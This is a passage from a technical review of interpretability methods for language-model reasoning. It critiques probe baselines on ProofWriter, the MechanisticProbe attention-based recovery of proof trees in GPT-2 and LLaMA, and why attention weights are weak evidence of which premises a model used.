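| Baseline | What the probe or rule uses | Explanation it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy | The same architecture with random weights | The wording and architecture are enough | Word knowledge that the model gained in training |
| Shuffled labels | Real hidden states, gold labels in random order | Chance, or the same problems in training and test data | Surface cues; a probe that does the deduction |
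| Statement without context | Hidden states from a run on that statement alone | The statement's own wording reveals its label | Cues elsewhere in the problem |
| Word counts | How often each word occurs | Vocabulary is enough | Word order and position |
| Surface rule | Position, length, the word "if", words shared with the question | Simple regularities of the generator | Regularities that nobody thought of |
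| Base-rate rule | How common each label is | Uneven label frequencies | Everything else |

The collapse of the shuffled-label probe in the table's second row is weak evidence that the real probe's success does not come from its own power, though Zhong and colleagues interpret it that way. Random labels don't carry over to new problems, so even a probe powerful enough to learn the deduction itself would collapse. Shuffling labels is mainly useful for catching errors in the experiment.

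The untrained copy is more informative if the researcher tunes its probe as carefully as the trained model's. Kutluozen and colleagues probed an image model for the positions of objects. With the same fixed penalty on large weights, the probes explained 88% of the variation in position for the trained model and 33% for an untrained copy. When the researchers tuned the penalty for the untrained copy, its figure rose to 66%.

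Text-only baselines can come close to hidden-state probes. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probes for the kind of reasoning operation a passage performs. Its hidden-state probes beat a word-count classifier overall, but the classifier was slightly better at detecting when a passage breaks a problem into parts, because such passages use stereotyped phrases. In *Why2Speak*, probes applied before the model had written any reasoning, which is the stage that matters for implicit reasoning, beat a text-only classifier only modestly.

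A tougher test uses examples whose surface cues point to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes for the abilities that a query requires, includes 220 deliberately misleading queries. The probe scored 79.09% on these, while three text-only baselines scored about 62%. Vompa and Tammet's edited problems, which keep nearly the same wording but have the opposite answer, could be used in the same way for proofs.

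Surface-rule baselines can use the features that *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) lists for steps in written reasoning, including relative position, length, and similarity to the prompt and to earlier steps. The number to report is the probe's lead over the strongest of all these baselines. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports this difference over six repetitions of cross-validation, with its standard deviation.

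### A probe at 0.90 and a rule at 0.86

Suppose a probe for direct links scores an F1 of 0.90 on ProofWriter. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted links that are real, with recall, the share of real links that the probe predicts.

In Zhong and colleagues' test set, 5,425 of the 6,026 pairs of statements one level apart have a direct link, compared with only 1,173 of the 11,878 pairs two or more levels apart. The rule "two statements have a link if they are one level apart" therefore has a precision of 5,425 / 6,026 = 0.90 and a recall of 5,425 / 6,598 = 0.82, for an F1 of 0.86. The rule uses the gold levels, so it can't be applied from the text alone. But a probe could score this well by detecting levels, without any information about which particular statements support each other.

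Hou and colleagues normalise a probe's score by dividing its gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible. Here the probe scores 0.90 and the baseline 0.86, so the normalised score is (0.90 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.29. If the baseline were an untrained copy of the model that scored 0.40, the same probe would get (0.90 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.83. A normalised score therefore means little unless the baseline is strong.

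The remaining 0.04 could come from very different abilities. One probe might reject all 601 unlinked pairs that the rule gets wrong, yet find no link that spans more than one level. Another might repeat all 601 mistakes but find 500 of the 1,173 longer links. Both would have an F1 of 0.90, but only the second would detect dependencies like the one between "Fiona is green" and "Fiona is nice", which the rule misses completely. Reporting F1 separately for each distance between levels would distinguish the two probes.

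The two numbers also need to use the same measure. The rule's accuracy, the share of all pairs it classifies correctly, is 0.90, so the probe would have no lead if its 0.90 were also an accuracy.

### Splitting the scores

Baseline accuracy depends on the problem, so a single average can hide where a probe succeeds. Always answering "not needed" is right half the time when a proof needs two of four premises, and 90% of the time when it needs two of 20. A probe whose accuracy rises as the researcher adds distractors may therefore not be selecting premises any better.

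If a classifier guesses which pairs are linked, its average precision, which summarises precision across all cut-offs, equals the share of pairs that are linked. In Zhong and colleagues' data, that share is 0.90 for pairs one level apart and 0.08 for pairs five levels apart. A probe with an average precision of 0.5 would be worse than guessing on the first group and far better on the second. Scores broken down by proof depth and number of distractors therefore need a separate baseline for each group.

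Testing on unseen depths checks whether what the probe learned extends beyond its training examples. One might train it on proofs up to depth 3 and test it on depths 4 and 5, using a model that can solve the deeper problems. The baselines should get the same test. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on pictures in one drawing style and tested them on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy, so the trained model still scored higher.

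### New combinations of features

A probe can also fail when familiar features appear in a new combination. Barin-Pacela and colleagues built artificial activations in which only a few concepts are active at once. In a simple version with three concepts, the training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A probe for the first concept can then rely partly on signs of the second. Because the concepts overlap in the activations, a linear boundary that separates the training examples may also misclassify the new combination.

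With up to 500 concepts, linear probes scored about 0.83 on new combinations. A method that first learns to separate the activations into individual concepts scored 0.92, but it fell behind the linear probe with many more concepts. The two scored almost the same on activations from real language models, where they were tested on familiar combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so nobody has measured how badly probes fail on new combinations there.

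In image models, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that probes trained on some combinations of concepts did better on unseen combinations as the training combinations became more diverse. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon generalised widely to others, although accuracy was 6.6% to 14.0% higher within the same phenomenon, depending on where in the sentence the probe read.

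Generated deduction problems suit this kind of test because the researcher controls every feature. The training set could contain one-condition rules at heights 1 and 2 but two-condition rules only at height 1, with two-condition rules at height 2 reserved for the test. A probe that infers height from the number of conditions will underestimate the height of those reserved rules.

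## Recovering the tree from attention weights

MechanisticProbe rebuilds a proof tree from attention weights alone. Hou and colleagues published it in 2023 and tested it on two older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. LLaMA-7B answered ProofWriter questions and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) that are annotated in STREET. Hou and colleagues concluded that both models often reason step by step along the gold tree. The evidence for this is fairly good on the number task but much weaker on ProofWriter.

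### From attention weights to a tree

If the question in the Erin problem were "Erin is rough" instead of "Erin is white", the proof would take one step and need only statements 1 and 3. The probe should pick these two out of the five, and give "Erin is cold" height 0 and the rule height 1.

The probe reads only the last token's attention weights, so Hou and colleagues checked what information this loses in GPT-2. For k = 2, they put the smallest number at position 8 of every list and the second smallest at position 12, removed the heads that mostly attend to fixed positions, and plotted the attention of all 16 tokens. Most tokens attended to these two numbers in the lower layers and to the second smallest in the upper layers, as the last token does.

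LLaMA's problems end with a question of several tokens, so here they used the whole question instead of its last token. For each layer ℓ and statement i, Hou and colleagues compute

x(ℓ, i) = mean over heads [ max over question tokens q ( mean over tokens t of statement i ( A[q, t] ) ) ]

where A[q, t] is the weight that question token q gives to statement token t in one head. They average within a statement because ProofWriter's statements share many words, so the largest single weight would hardly distinguish them. "Erin is cold" ends up with one number per layer, which is high if some token of the question attends strongly to that statement.

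The method keeps each layer's attention weights separate. Earlier work often multiplied the weights through the layers to trace each token's information back to the input. In a model whose tokens see only earlier text, this attributes almost everything to the first token, because the first token can attend only to itself. If every other token gives it a weight of at least ε in each layer, the share of a token's information that comes from tokens other than the first is at most 1 − ε times what it was one layer earlier. After L layers, the first token accounts for at least 1 − (1 − ε)^L of each token's information, which is 81% for ε = 0.05 and 32 layers. The derivation leaves out the part of the hidden state that each token carries over from the layer below, so real models should mix information more slowly.

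Hou and colleagues tested which layers LLaMA needs by switching off attention one layer at a time, starting from the top, and leaving it off if accuracy had fallen by less than 5 points in total. With four solved examples in its prompt, LLaMA kept attention in 19 layers for ProofWriter and 17 for ARC. A version fine-tuned on ProofWriter kept it in 14. Accuracy fell by about 2 points overall. Nearly all the dropped layers were at the top, which suggests that most of the information needed from the premises has reached the question a little past the middle of the network.

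The two nearest-neighbour classifiers then take these lists of numbers as input. In the released code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), the eight most similar stored statements vote on the label, with closer ones weighted more heavily. The classifier that assigns heights receives only the statements that the gold proof uses, so the other classifier's selection mistakes don't affect it. Hou and colleagues report the two scores separately and do not report how often the probe gets a complete tree right.

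Both are normalised scores, computed from macro-F1 (the F1 for each label, averaged over the labels) with an untrained model as the baseline:

score = (F1 − F1 untrained) / (1 − F1 untrained)

For GPT-2 with k = 2, the usefulness probe, which predicts whether the proof needs a given number, has an F1 of 96.77% on the fine-tuned model and 48.60% on an untrained one. Its score is (96.77 − 48.60) / (100 − 48.60) = 93.7%.

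### The k-th smallest number

For k = 3 and a list containing 7, 18, 41 and thirteen larger numbers, the answer is 41. In the tree that Hou and colleagues use, 41 is at height 1, with 7 and 18 below it at height 0. The other thirteen numbers are distractors. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for each k from 1 to 8 on 980,000 random lists, so the input consists only of the numbers.

Accuracy fell from 99.6% at k = 1 to 91.3% at k = 8. The usefulness score was 93.7% at k = 2 and reached its low of 76.6% at k = 7. The second classifier's height score stayed between 88.2% and 98.1%. GPT-2 without fine-tuning never gave the right answer, and its usefulness scores were between 6% and 26%.

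Two of the height scores in the main table do not follow from the raw F1s in the paper's appendix. For GPT-2 without fine-tuning at k = 5, raw F1s of 55.48 and 54.86 give 1.4%, but the table has 13.81%, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. For the fine-tuned model at k = 7, the raw figures give 94.9% instead of 91.56%, and the raw F1 is identical to the one for k = 6. Neither discrepancy affects the conclusion. The score can fall below 0, although Hou and colleagues describe it as lying between 0 and 1. It does so at k = 7, where GPT-2 without fine-tuning did slightly worse than an untrained model.

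To find out when the information appears, they gave the probe the attention from layer 1 only, then from layers 1 and 2, and so on up to all 12. The usefulness score was high within the first few layers, but the height score did not become high until layer 10. This fits the averaged attention weights, in which the last token attends to all k smallest numbers in the lower layers and to the k-th smallest in the upper ones.

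The usefulness score is more informative than the height score. GPT-2 has to output a number from its list, and if it copies that number, it will probably attend to it at the end, however it found it. A high height score could therefore reflect the copying. A high usefulness score is harder to explain this way, because a model that found 41 directly would have no obvious reason to attend to 7 and 18 first.

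A harder version of the task gives some further support to a two-stage account. With lists of 64 numbers and k up to 32, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 15%. The usefulness score stayed above 30%, but the height score dropped to 0 at around k = 20. Hou and colleagues infer that GPT-2 selects the small numbers and then picks out the k-th, and that the second stage fails before the first. Fine-tuning only the attention parameters or only the MLPs gave about the same probe scores as fine-tuning the whole model. The scores differed only when they trained just the bias terms (added constants), which gave a model with 76.8% accuracy.

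### Removing heads from GPT-2

To find out whether GPT-2 uses what the probe detects, Hou and colleagues also removed attention heads from the model, which has 144. For each head, they averaged the last token's attention weights over the test lists, once by the rank of the number and once by its position in the list. They computed the entropy of each average, which is low when a head concentrates on a few ranks or a few positions. Most heads were sensitive either to a number's size or to its position.

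Removing the 10% of heads most sensitive to size caused a large drop in accuracy, while removing the 40% most sensitive to position barely changed it. For k = 1, the model remained accurate even with 90% of its heads removed, starting with the most position-sensitive.

Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reasons along the tree. The test shows that GPT-2 needs heads that respond to size, but every way of finding the k-th smallest number depends on size. A model that compared all 16 numbers at once would also fail without those heads. They chose the heads by entropy rather than by the probe, and did not report how the probe's scores changed after they removed the heads. The test covers only the number task, and they ran nothing comparable on LLaMA, so it provides no evidence about ProofWriter or ARC.

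### LLaMA on ProofWriter and ARC

These are the scores for depth-1 ProofWriter problems, where the number of statements includes the distractors:

| Statements | Accuracy, 4-shot | Usefulness, 4-shot | Usefulness, fine-tuned | Height, 4-shot | Height, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.8% | none | none | undefined | undefined |
| 4 | 95.1% | 44.8% | 48.1% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 27.4% | 40.1% | 83.8% | 96.4% |
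| 12 | 90.5% | 26.2% | 32.7% | 77.6% | 93.5% |
| 16 | 89.6% | 17.2% | 21.1% | 77.9% | 89.3% |
| 20 | 88.4% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 80.0% | 94.1% |
| 24 | 86.1% | 9.4% | 17.3% | 80.3% | 94.4% |

The fine-tuned model was 100% accurate throughout. With two statements, the proof needs both, so there is nothing to select. Hou and colleagues list the height scores for this case as 100, but the untrained model's raw F1 is also 100. It separates the two heights as well as the trained model does, so the formula gives 0/0.

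The fine-tuned model has higher probing scores than the 4-shot model at depth 1 but not at depth 0, where the proof is a single fact that settles the question directly. The usefulness score at depth 0 was 57.2% for the 4-shot model and 49.1% for the fine-tuned one, which contradicts the paper's statement that the fine-tuned model always has higher probing scores.

The 4-shot setting is a narrow basis for conclusions. Hou and colleagues chose it because LLaMA scored highest with it. LLaMA scored about 50%, no better than guessing, with no examples in the prompt, and only 52% to 55% with eight. In a separate table, the 4-shot model scores 78.3% on depth-1 problems, lower than every group in the table above, and the paper does not explain the difference.

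On ARC, the usefulness scores were 97.5% at depth 1 and 96.5% at depth 2, much higher than on ProofWriter, and the height scores were 61.7% and 53.4%. LLaMA got only about 56% of these questions right, even though it attended differently to the needed statements than to the others in nearly every problem. The *MechanisticProbe* code adds the annotators' intermediate conclusions to the original statements in the prompt, so LLaMA did not have to derive the conclusions whose heights the probe predicts.

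### The order of the layers in LLaMA

On ProofWriter, the usefulness score levels off after layer 2, while the height score keeps rising until the middle layers. Hou and colleagues also trained probes for each height and found that LLaMA identifies statements at height 0 by layer 2 and those at height 1 in the middle layers. They interpret this as LLaMA selecting the facts before building the next level of the tree.

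Word matching, which a head in the first two layers can do, could account for the early part. The question "Erin is rough" shares "Erin" with the fact needed to answer it and "rough" with the rule needed. Distractors often share these words too, which would explain why the usefulness score is low in long problems. A baseline that counts shared words would test this, but the paper's only baseline is the untrained model.

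The rising height score is weak evidence of order because each layer's probe receives the attention from that layer and all earlier ones. The score would also climb smoothly if every layer gave a slightly noisy reading of the same property, because the noise would average out as layers were added. The differences between the two heights are small, and the axis of the plot comparing them runs only from about 0.5 to 0.6.

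### Height at depth 1 is nearly sentence type

A probe can tell height 0 from the rest by the word "if", and at depth 1 the rest is only height 1. With the labels in the *MechanisticProbe* code, predicting height is therefore the same as telling a fact from a rule whenever the rule has one condition. (When a rule has two conditions, the code gives the second fact height 1 as well, which looks like a bug. A probe that only detected sentence type would get those facts wrong.)

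Rules are also longer than facts, and the code rebuilds each prompt with all the facts before all the rules, so length and position both indicate whether a statement is a fact or a rule. This is probably why the untrained model gets a perfect score when there are only two statements.

LLaMA could score well on height because it attends differently to conditional sentences, whether or not the proof needs them. The untrained baseline does not rule this out. With four or more statements, the untrained model's raw F1 on height falls to between 44% and 55%, close to guessing, but that model has not learned to treat "if" differently from other words, whereas any trained language model has.

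A direct test would be to run the height probe on distractors, such as "Dave is young" and "If someone is young then they are kind" in the Erin problem. If the probe separated these two as reliably as statements 1 and 3, it would be detecting sentence type. Hou and colleagues gave the height probe only the statements that the proof needs, so they did not make this comparison. Height scores were lower on ARC, where the statements are ordinary sentences rather than facts and rules, but LLaMA was also much less accurate there.

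### An accurate model with a low probe score

With 24 statements, fine-tuned LLaMA answers every question correctly, but its usefulness score is 17.3%. The 4-shot model's score of 9.4% comes from a raw F1 of 53.25, against 48.40 for the untrained model. A rule that never marks a statement as needed would score about the same as the untrained model. When the proof needs 2 of the 24 statements, this rule has an F1 of 95.7% on the distractors and 0 on the needed premises, which averages 47.8%. The 4-shot probe beats this rule by about five points. The fine-tuned model's raw F1 of 57.34 implies an F1 of only about 20% on the needed premises.

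One explanation is that the model uses the right premises, but the question's averaged attention does not show it. Information can reach the question through other tokens, and averaging 32 heads can hide the few that select premises. The usefulness score would then be weak evidence of how the model reasons.

The other explanation is that the model doesn't need the premises to answer. The *MechanisticProbe* code discards every question without a proof. If ProofWriter generates questions the way RuleTaker does, the remaining questions with the answer "false" are negations of statements the generator had derived. For example, "Erin is rough" would be true and "Erin is not rough" false. A model could then answer correctly by checking whether the question contains "not", except when the derived statement is itself negative. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 100% at every depth from 0 to 3, which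 could come from correct deduction or from a cue like this one. Hou and colleagues do not report a test that would distinguish the two, such as accuracy without the premises.

The comparison with the untrained model is also uneven. In the code, the 4-shot model sees four solved examples, and its probe uses the strongest weight from the question and 19 layers. The untrained model sees no examples, and its probe averages over the question and uses all 32 layers. These choices could explain some of the difference in scores, but it isn't clear in which direction they affect it.

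### Correlation with accuracy

Hou and colleagues also asked whether LLaMA answers more accurately when the probe scores higher. They drew 2,048 random batches of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems and computed the 4-shot model's accuracy and both probe scores on each batch. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the usefulness score. The two probe scores were uncorrelated (0.0001).

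Whatever the height probe detects does seem to go with right answers, and problem size doesn't seem to explain this. Accuracy and probe scores both tend to be lower on larger problems, and the batches differ in their mix of sizes, but that would also make the two probe scores rise and fall together, and they don't. Since height overlaps with sentence type, though, the probe may be detecting how distinctly LLaMA treats facts and rules, which a model might need to do for any method of answering. If LLaMA does answer by building proof trees, it is also odd that selecting the right premises matters so little.

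A second experiment changed one distractor in each problem, for example from "Dave is young" to "That Dave is young is false", which should leave the answer unchanged. Accuracy then fell by around 10 points in batches with a height score below 0.7 and rose by around 4 points in batches with a higher score. Hou and colleagues concluded that LLaMA is more robust when it encodes the gold tree.

The released code instead always changes the first sentence of the problem. It is meant to choose sentences at random until it finds one outside the proof, but it compares the sentence's text with a proof written in labels such as "triple1", so it never finds a match. If the proof needs the first sentence, negating it can change the correct answer, and the experiment then counts the model as wrong for following the new text. If the paper's results come from this version, the drop in accuracy may partly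 measure how often the first sentence was a needed premise.

### Later attention-based recoveries

Later work has mostly studied models that write out their reasoning, to find which earlier steps each written step draws on. It also tends to examine attention heads individually, because averaging them would blur different patterns together. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) shows such patterns in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on a ProofWriter problem. In some heads, each token attends almost entirely to itself, while in others, a copied run of tokens attends strongly to the original.

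Several methods select heads by what they attend to. *ATTNPO* (2026) looks for heads that attend more to essential reasoning steps than to redundant ones, using 300 questions that a small reasoning model usually gets right. Three other models label each step, and the method keeps only steps on which all three agree and solutions that contain both kinds of step. It can therefore compare steps within the same solution, which removes some of the differences between problems that can mislead a probe like Hou and colleagues', which pools statements from different problems. However, the labels are other models' judgments and are not taken from gold proofs.

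*Thought Anchors* (2025) finds the sentences that matter most in written reasoning using "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attend most to sentences that set out a plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and little to those that carry out a calculation. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with a second measure, which regenerates the text and tracks how much a sentence changes what follows. Receiver heads are not well suited to finding links between two particular sentences. For that, the paper blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the predictions for later sentences change.

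Hou and colleagues reduced the attention pattern to one row per layer, so they could not see how one premise draws on another. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) keeps these links. It treats every token at every layer as a node, and connects two nodes in successive layers if the strongest head between them gives a high weight. Following the connections back from the last token at the last layer gives a graph that looks like a tree, in which successive layers attend to wider stretches of the text. The graph also contains redundant and crossing connections. The paper suggests that it may be several overlaid trees, some of which serve predictions at earlier tokens. If so, the part that leads to the answer would need to be separated from the rest.

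*Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* compares GPT-2 with the newer model Gemma-2-9B. Given "Wren is a sterpus" and "Sterpuses are transparent", GPT-2 repeats that Wren is a sterpus, while Gemma-2-9B correctly concludes that Wren is transparent. The paper sums the attention each token receives. In models that reason correctly, the next word the reasoning calls for tends to receive more attention, while one GPT-2 head attends heavily to "Every" and "is". The two models also differ in size, training and many other respects, so the comparison does not show that the attention pattern causes the success.

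Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, come closest to the question that Hou and colleagues asked about LLaMA. They had four models write proofs in a symbolic format and used activation patching to find the heads that choose the next premise, decide whether to add another, and choose the rule. These made up about 3% of all heads, and the heads that read facts were mostly in earlier layers than those that made the choices. Removing them greatly reduced accuracy on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, but only slightly on a test of general knowledge. The models wrote out every step, so it is unclear whether they use the same heads when they answer immediately. Zhong and colleagues look for the proof in hidden states instead.

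## Why attention weights are weak evidence of which premises were used

Reading a proof tree from attention weights makes sense only if the weights reflect which premises the model uses. Researchers have argued since 2019 about the more general question of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models simpler than transformers. A recurrent network (BiLSTM) processed the text word by word in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and the model made its prediction from that average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, words with large weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should give different predictions.

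"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compares attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each word, and with the effect of deleting each word. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ was between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients, depending on the dataset, and between 0.05 and 0.44 for deletion. On questions that require chaining two statements, the task closest to a two-step proof, the average was 0.17 for gradients and 0.11 for deletion, although the model got only 48% of these questions right.

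Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative attention weights. One model classified a movie review as negative and gave a large weight to the word "waste", but very different weights, which favoured words such as "was", gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations that Jain and Wallace reported. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

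Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. On two news datasets this lowered F1 by less than a point, so the models hardly needed attention and these datasets could not show whether it explains predictions. On the remaining four, they trained complete models to match the original predictions with weights as different as possible from the originals, and largely succeeded. They then used each set of weights to guide a simple network that processes every word in isolation. For detecting diabetes in hospital records, this network had an F1 of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.699 with weights it learned itself. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. On one dataset, however, the alternative weights worked equally well, and Wiegreffe and Pinter warned against treating attention as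 the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

A proof tree recovered from attention weights is supposed to show which premises the model actually used. A second set of weights that gives the same answer but a different tree therefore undermines the recovered tree, even if both trees are valid proofs.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends methods designed to measure which input words matter, such as gradients. Recent work mostly takes a middle position. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) treats the debate as open and seeks to combine attention with such methods. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) rates that combination above attention alone. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude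 that attention patterns are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test by changing the model. They attribute the case for intervention partly to Wiegreffe and Pinter, whose paper makes the weaker claim that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by "explanation".

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of several transformers, which increased the average attention weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement, and in OPT-1.3B gains at short distances offset losses at long ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but in only two runs. They checked the increase in attention weight only for tokens five positions apart, so the lack of effect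 at longer distances may mean that the intervention failed to raise the weight there.

Dangal and Shakya's other main argument is less convincing. OPT-1.3B found a fact 80 tokens back in 84.0% of trials, and LLaMA-3.2-1B did so in 58.5%. They describe this as the opposite of what one would predict from attention, but OPT's attention also falls off more slowly with distance than LLaMA's, so one would expect this result if attention mattered.

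These experiments don't explain how attention weights could produce a wrong proof tree. There are at least five ways.

### A weight says how much, not what

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token i as

y(i) = Σ over j of α(i, j) · f(x(j))

where α(i, j) is the weight on token j and f(x(j)) is a vector that the head computes from that token, here called its value vector. A large weight on a short vector adds little.

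Suppose that a head at the last token of the Erin problem gives a weight of 0.8 to "Dave is young" and 0.2 to "Erin is cold". To keep the sum simple, treat each statement as one token with a two-number vector, (0.5, 0) for Dave and (0, 4) for Erin. The output is

0.8 × (0.5, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 4) = (0.4, 0) + (0, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.8)

The distractor, Dave, has four times the attention weight of Erin but contributes half as much. A proof tree built from the weights would include Dave and might leave out Erin.

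Kobayashi and colleagues measured these vector lengths in BERT. In the head where they varied most, the longest vector was 13 times the length of the shortest, so the example is possible. It isn't typical, though, since the standard deviation in an average head was only 22% of the mean. The distortion was worst for special tokens and punctuation. For the marker that separates two passages, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06.

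They use the length of the weighted vector, ‖α f(x)‖, instead of α. This corrects the example above and also discounts common words, which tend to have short vectors in BERT. However, a vector's length does not show whether later layers use its contents. Two long vectors can also point in opposite directions and cancel. And a long vector at the tokens of statement 3 may contain mostly information from statement 1.

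### Tokens that already contain other statements

After the first layer, a token's hidden state can also contain information from earlier tokens. The last token can therefore get "cold" from the tokens of rule 3 without attending to statement 1, "Erin is cold". A tree built from the last token's attention weights would then omit statement 1, although the answer depends on it. If rule 3 came before statement 1, the tokens of statement 1 could take in the rule instead, and the last token might attend only to statement 1. The same deduction would then produce a different tree because the premises were in a different order.

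Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation. They also tested a network that processed each word separately before attention, so its word vectors could not contain information from other words. For this network, the average correlation between weights and gradients was between 0.48 and 0.84.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed following the weights back through all the layers, a method called attention rollout. Because each token also carries over its own hidden state from the layer below, they first mix the attention matrix W with the identity matrix I:

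A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout then multiplies the matrices of successive layers. Suppose the last token attends to rule 3 with weight 0.9, and rule 3 attends to statement 1 with weight 0.8 in the layer below. This route adds (0.5 × 0.9) × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.18 to statement 1's rollout score, even if the last token never attends to statement 1 directly. A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token.

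Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural after a phrase like "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured the change in the prediction. The table gives the rank correlation between that change and each attention measure, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
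|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw weights are a good guide in the first layer, where tokens have not yet mixed, and nearly useless in the next three. Rollout corrects this in the small model. But in a larger pretrained model that classifies sentence sentiment, every method correlated poorly with gradients (in the last layer, 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow). Like raw weights, rollout also ignores the value vectors that the weights multiply. The results in the table come from a model in which every token can attend to the whole text, but rollout has a more serious problem in models that generate text.

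### Attention sinks

In those models, a large share of the attention weight goes to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that in texts of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention weight to the first token in all but the two lowest layers.

The first token can attend only to itself, so it never takes in information from the rest of the text, while every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains the attention sink by this asymmetry. A head with nothing useful to collect must still distribute weights that add up to 1, and the first token is a convenient place for them. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other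 tokens, so this weight moves little information. The sink may even be useful because it limits mixing between tokens, which tends to make hidden states uninformative when repeated, as *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes.

If a prompt began with "Erin is cold", the first token would be "Erin", and statement 1 could get a large weight for reasons unrelated to the proof. If "Dave is young" came first, that weight would go to a distractor instead. Many models add a special marker at the start of the text, which takes this weight and leaves less for the premises. The effect also depends on the layer. In the models trained for *From Attention to Activation* (2024), the first token's share of attention is largest in the middle layers, where Hou and colleagues located LLaMA's second reasoning step.

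Attention sinks can distort a measurement without being obvious. When Dangal and Shakya plotted attention against distance, LLaMA-3.2-1B appeared to give 3.7 times as much weight to tokens 100 positions back as to tokens 5 positions back. Because of how they had sampled positions, the more distant token was the first token, which acts as a sink, and they excluded it.

Weight on the first token is easy to ignore, but it is harder to decide whether to ignore weight on punctuation. Kobayashi and colleagues found that periods and commas get large weights in BERT but contribute little. In a model whose tokens attend only to earlier text, however, the period after a statement is the first token that can encode the whole statement, so weight on it might be important. Dangal and Shakya found that inserting commas at clause boundaries disturbed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words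 did, and concluded that punctuation contributes through its hidden states. But they inserted the random words at different positions, which may explain part of the difference.

Sinks are also the reason rollout fails in these models. Hou and colleagues showed that multiplying attention weights across layers shifts credit towards the first token, and adding the identity matrix only slows this shift. If every token gives the first token a weight of at least ε in each layer, each layer multiplies the share of credit that goes to other tokens by at most 1 − ε/2, compared with 1 − ε without the identity matrix. With ε = 0.5, about the size of a strong sink, the first token has at least 1 − 0.75^10 = 94% of the credit after ten layers. Abnar and Zuidema warned of a bias towards initial tokens and suggested correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to. That correction would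 not remove a sink, because a sink receives far more than an equal share of attention from every position.

### Averaging over heads

Suppose one of 32 heads gives the needed premise a weight of 0.9 and the other 31 give it 0.02 each. The average is (0.9 + 31 × 0.02) / 32 = 0.0475. If all 32 heads give a distractor a weight of 0.05, the distractor has the higher average, although no head attends to it strongly. Hou and colleagues list this as a limitation of their probe.

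In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) describe a model that correctly answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head attended to the three field-goal distances in the text, but the average over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary word. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. For each of 2,000 training texts, they hid random parts of the text from the model 32 times and measured how much less likely its response became. They then fitted the coefficients so that the weighted sum of attention predicted these changes. On new texts, AT2 matched methods that hide parts of each text dozens of times, and it consistently beat plain averaging.

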